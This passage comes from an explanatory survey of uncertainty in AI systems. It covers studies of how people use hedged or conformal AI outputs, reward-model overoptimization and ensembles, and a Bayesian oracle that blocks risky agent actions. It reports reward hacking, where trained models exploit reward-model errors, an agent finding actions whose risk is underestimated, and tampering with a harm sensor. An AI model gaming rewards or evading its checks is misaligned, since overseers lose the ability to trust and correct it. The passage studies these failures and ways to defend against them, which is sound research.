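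In another experiment, they replaced uncertain concepts with their true values. Accuracy on the restaurant reviews rose by 18.7 points when they replaced the five most ambiguous concepts and by 6.4 points when they replaced the five with the highest epistemic estimate. But that dataset has only four concepts, so both methods should have corrected all of them, and the difference is hard to explain. A second dataset with 20 concepts showed a similar gap, but it has no record of human disagreement, so it is unclear whether the ambiguity estimate measured ambiguity there.

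### Where doubt appears inside a language model

Neither a counterfactual nor a concept range explains how uncertainty arises in a network. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* comes closer by comparing uncertainty at four points inside a language model. Each layer adds updates to a list of numbers called the hidden state. The model turns the hidden state into token probabilities, which determine which answers it gives and what they mean. Information can be lost between the hidden state and the meaning but not gained, since an answer's meaning, for example, does not preserve its wording.

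The experiment trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was right. The probes started from the meanings of 20 sampled answers, and each later version added information from one point further inside. These are AUROCs for two models on two sets of factual questions:

| Information available to the probe | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA |
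|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| Plus hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Plus layer updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.900 | 0.913 |

The meanings already contain most of the usable signal. On multiple-choice questions, the inner points added about 0.01 or less. The hidden states were most useful for confident errors, which matters for safety because agreement between samples misses them.

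These results concern detection more than explanation. A probe gives its user only another score. Its success shows that the hidden state contains information about correctness, but not where that information came from or whether the model uses it when answering. In the experiment, one part of the hidden state that has little influence on the token probabilities predicted correctness well on its own but added almost nothing when combined with the rest. Finding a signal in one place therefore doesn't show what causes it. To find the cause, researchers would have to alter the signal and see whether the answer or the model's stated confidence changed.

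### Prediction sets and human accuracy

Only tests with people can show whether any of this information leads to better decisions. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomized trial with 450 paid participants. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set, which is larger when the model is less certain. The three-answer sets and the conformal sets contained the right answer about equally often.

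The effect size here is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread between individuals:

| Task | Conformal sets against no help | Conformal sets against three answers | Accuracy of the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

All six differences were statistically significant. For the emotions, an effect of 0.4 meant an accuracy of 59.1% instead of 55.4%. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

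On emotions and names, however, the model alone was more accurate than people who had its help. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, which is much like an ordinary prediction. The trial had no group that saw only the model's top answer or its confidence, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from communicating doubt. The model was especially poor at recognizing some objects in the photographs, such as bandages and batteries, and its sets tended to make people less accurate on these than they were without help.

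*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best use of a conformal set is also underdefined, because the set does not determine how people should combine it with their own knowledge. Cresswell and colleagues' participants chose an answer from the set 92% to 99% of the time, close to the coverage rate they had been told. That is sensible for laypeople, but a specialist with information the model lacks may have good reason to look outside the set more often.

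### "I'm not sure, but…"

Chatbots can express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people, most of them helped by a fictional AI search engine, answered yes-or-no medical questions. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants trusted them less, agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from less reliance on the system's wrong answers, though some reliance remained. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

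Kim and colleagues assigned the doubtful phrases at random to right and wrong answers, so the phrases carried no information about which answers were wrong, and the benefit must have come from general caution. That is encouraging for developers who lack a good uncertainty estimate, but it is not evidence that premise 1 holds or that people can use an estimate selectively. With a more accurate system, random doubt would mostly turn people away from right answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports earlier work in which hedging reduced people's confidence and acceptance without making them more accurate.

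Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those introduced by "I'm pretty confident it's". All the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so smaller differences may be due to chance. Numbers avoid some of the ambiguity of such phrases. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), percentages have improved people's performance in some studies but can be hard to interpret and act on.

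### More detail, fewer checks

A chatbot's answer usually contains several claims, some more doubtful than others, so marking the doubtful parts might be more useful than one overall score. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared these options with 192 participants, 48 in each group. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. They could also follow links or search the web:

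| Display | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading for each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

No display improved people's accuracy, and the differences were not statistically significant. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement rose from 52% to 57% when the AI was wrong and from 83% to 89% when it was right. Scores for each reasoning step reduced people's confidence in their own answers ($d = -0.40$), but also led them to check less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Elsewhere, the paper reports a click rate of 12% to 20% for this group, so the size of the drop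 is uncertain.

One participant in that group said the AI tool had already summarized the key information. A detailed display of uncertainty can apparently look so thorough that users see no need to check other sources. This is bad for safety because the scores came from the same model as the answers.

The experiment does not show that accurate estimates would fail too. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, and the model, GPT-4o mini, was old and small by 2026 standards. The displays also differed in how the scores were calculated and drawn, so the level of detail may not explain every difference in the results.

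Explanations of the answer itself can have a similar effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading an explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation did not make them more accurate. The reported test statistics imply only about 27 participants, but their accuracy was far below the AI's, which they were told was about 76%.

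*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes two further obstacles. In one earlier study, seeing the AI's confidence did not improve people's decisions, because they struggled with the same cases on which its confidence was low and had no better answer of their own. In another, by Rechkemmer and Yin, whether people accepted an answer depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the stated confidence. A doctor who has seen a system give the right diagnosis a hundred times may therefore pay little attention when it reports low confidence on the next patient.

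## Uncertainty about what a system is being trained to pursue

Developers also use uncertainty estimates while training a system, before doctors or chatbot users act on its individual answers. They do this to guard against errors in a learned measure of what people want.

### Reward models

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train a network to predict human judgments. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The network, known as a reward model, gives each answer a score $r$, and training adjusts its weights until the scores predict people's choices:

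$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time.

Developers use these scores in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Both methods can favor an answer because the reward model scores it too high.

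Overoptimization occurs when the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this without paying for large numbers of human judgments. It used a "gold" reward model in place of people to supply the comparisons for training other reward models. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose at first and then declined as the language model moved further from its starting point.

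### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose five answers are each worth 5 points, and the reward model's errors are +1, −2, 0, +3 and −2. The errors average zero, so the scores of 6, 3, 5, 8 and 3 are right on average. But best-of-five sampling picks the answer that scored 8, which is 3 points too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

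The overestimate grows with the number of options. For $N$ equally good options, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives its average size as the standard deviation of the errors times the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.8 points with 3 options, 1.5 with 10, 2.5 with 100 and 3.9 with 10,000. The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulations confirms.

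When all the answers are equally good, the chosen one may be worse than its score suggested, but no other choice would have been better. The curse leads to worse choices when the reward model makes larger errors on bad answers. Suppose it correctly gives one good answer 5 points, while 100 bad answers worth 0 points get scores with a standard deviation of 3. Each bad answer has only a 5% chance of outscoring the good one, but the chance that at least one of them does is 99%.

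The same problem affects systems that test changes to themselves and keep the one with the best result. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a harmful change whose true effect is as large as the standard deviation of the measurement error. If both are 1 point, the change looks like an improvement in about 16% of tests, and those tests overestimate its effect by 1.53 points on average.

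### Penalizing disagreement

If developers knew the typical size of the error for each answer, they could subtract a multiple of it from the score. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) discusses this rule, which picks the option with the largest $y_i - c\,\sigma_i$, where $y_i$ is the estimate, $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation and $c$ a constant. In the example with 100 bad answers, setting $c = 2$ subtracts 6 points from each bad answer and nothing from the good one, which reduces the chance that a bad answer wins from 99% to about 1%.

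If every score had the same standard deviation, the rule would subtract the same amount from each, so the choice would not change. The remedy therefore depends on premise 1, that the uncertainty estimate is higher where the model is more often wrong.

An ordinary reward model doesn't report a standard deviation, so developers train several and use their disagreement, as with deep ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance, and the lowest score. Here are some invented scores from five reward models, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

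| Answer | True value | Five scores | Mean | Mean minus penalty | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2.0 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Off topic | 0 | 4.5, 4.5, 1.0, 1.0, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.0 |
| Padded with a needless list | 0.5 | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the correct one because two of the models badly overrate it. The penalty and the lowest score both reverse that order. No rule rejects the padded answer, because all five models overrate it by about the same amount.

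Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

$$e^{-s/\beta} = \frac{e^{-r_1/\beta} + e^{-r_2/\beta} + \dots + e^{-r_K/\beta}}{K}$$

Here $s$ is the combined score, $r_1$ to $r_K$ are the scores from the $K$ reward models, and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean of the scores, and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

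For the off-topic answer, whose scores are far from a bell curve, the full formula with $\beta = 1$ gives 1.63, while the variance penalty gives 1.15. Doubling the variance penalty would lower its result to −0.2, below every model's score. Five models also estimate the variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the variance must be well calibrated for the formula to set the size of the penalty, which is a form of premise 2. But Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked well, so a rough scale may be enough in practice.

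### Two tests of reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion weights to train five smaller ones, which had 44 million weights each in the main experiments. The smaller models learned from the gold model's choices on 46,000 requests and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training examples. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the choices to imitate disagreement between people.

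With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with single reward models, and by up to about 75% when some choices had been reversed. With reversed choices, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but penalizing their variance or using the lowest score did not.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers considerably worse. In the runs with reversed choices, disagreement among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when training maximized the mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Maximizing the mean had apparently pushed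 the language model toward answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

The gold model was itself a neural network, so this test left out systematic flaws in human comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons for two of their three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights, using a different random seed for each model. For each task, they then made five reward models from each language model, for a total of 25 per size.

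These reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. But when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Ordinary accuracy was therefore of little use for predicting how the models would behave once a system optimized their scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with those of the original language model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of their errors. When they used a separate language model to evaluate the results of reinforcement learning, they found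 more cases in which further optimization made the answers worse. Taking the lowest score generally did worse than the other rules, and taking the mean was usually best or close to it, so this test supports cautious scoring less than Coste and colleagues' test did.

The ensembles also failed in ways that no rule for combining scores could fix. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half the answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. On the third task, where the reward models scored whether a summary was consistent with its source, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. All the reward models rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

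### Errors that more reward models cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a larger ensemble can help. If $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If each model's error has a variance of 1 and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average error of five models has a variance of 0.60, and using 100 models lowers it only to 0.505. For two models with independent errors, the variance would be slightly lower, at 0.50.

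Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every reward model overrates lists by 1 point, the scores are the same as if lists really were 1 point better. To tell the difference, developers need outside evidence, such as new human judgments or a program that checks whether the answer is correct. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the trained system approaches the best one for the true reward, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the best one for the biased reward.

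Premise 3, that an estimate stays trustworthy on inputs unlike the training data, is therefore the hardest to satisfy here. In most applications, distribution shift comes from changes in the world, but here optimization causes it by moving the language model toward answers that the human comparisons did not include. Premise 4 is easier to satisfy than in a car or a hospital, because the safer action is usually to prefer another answer, which the training program can do automatically.

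Many recent methods estimate the uncertainty in new ways. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains one network to output a distribution of scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines uncertainty in the reward model with disagreement between the people who made the comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) adds conformal intervals with a coverage guarantee. The guarantee may fail as training changes the language model, unless developers recalibrate with new human judgments.

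*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles and a Bayesian final layer, on base models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. No method was best in every case, and the choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The predicted preferences were fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error below 10%. But the comparison used a fixed benchmark, so it did not test the methods on answers that a system had optimized for high scores.

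*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model can be accurate and calibrated on its data, yet predict a large benefit from the treatment that looks best when the real benefit is zero. That treatment lies where data are sparse, so the model's errors there barely affect its average accuracy.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a language model on fixed data while keeping it close to its original behavior can amplify reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, once the model starts learning from new answers. Developers often begin with this conservative training because they assume it makes later training safer.

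### Blocking actions that a plausible explanation calls harmful

An AI system could also be cautious in choosing its actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories of the world that all fit the evidence. One of them is correct, but the system doesn't know which. Averaging the theories' estimates of an action's risk may understate the true risk. If the system acts only when the highest estimate is acceptable, the true risk must be acceptable too.

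In practice some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the proposal ranks them by posterior probability. A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The system blocks an action if any plausible theory puts the chance of harm above a limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and $\alpha$ is 0.05:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share | Plausible? | Chance of harm |
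|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.1% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | Yes | 1% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 40% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | No | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by posterior probability, is 5.4%, so a system that used the average would allow the action. The cautious rule blocks it because of theory C.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance given by a plausible theory. The proof allows new situations to differ from old ones, but it assumes that the theories can be listed, that the system computes the posterior exactly, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. The last assumption is how the proof meets premise 3.

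The experimenters tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm's reward depended on the arm's known features and on a hidden setting with 1,024 possible values. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, so pursuing high rewards conflicted with safety. The experimenters ran 10,000 games of at most 25 turns each.

With 1,024 equally likely settings, a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the rule blocked almost every action, so the system caused few explosions but earned little. At medium values, the rule performed much like one based on the average chance of harm, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. At high values, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of an explosion. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but no clear advantage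 over averaging.

Even a rule that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%, because 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles to practical use:

- **Excessive caution.** Some simple theories may fit all the evidence and still call harmless actions harmful. One possible remedy is a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior.
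- **Cost.** A program can list 1,024 settings, but not every explanation of the real world. Neural networks would have to approximate the posterior and search for the cautious theories.
- **Choice of prior.** The guarantee is void if the prior leaves out the true theory. If the prior gives it a very low probability, $\alpha$ must be very small, which makes the system more cautious.
- **Errors in the risk estimate.** An agent might learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate. This would be the optimizer's curse again, with the harm estimate in place of the reward.

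The theories "harm occurred" and "a sensor recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the sensor works, so more data would not rule out either. With a small enough $\alpha$, the system keeps both theories and can block a first attempt to tamper with the sensor, if one of them counts tampering as harm.

In July 2026, the nonprofit LawZero announced a paper by a team under Bengio. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the paper gives a mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. Such a predictor could supply the harm estimates and would have no reason to distort them. But a separate system that proposes the actions could still exploit the predictor's unintentional errors.

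The proposal relies heavily on premise 2, because the system compares a probability of harm with a fixed limit. Premise 1 determines whether the proposal is useful, since a system that estimated every risk at 100% would satisfy the bound but could never act. Premise 4 requires blocking to be safe. In the simulation, the game ended when the rule blocked every action, but a car in fast traffic has no equally harmless way to stop.
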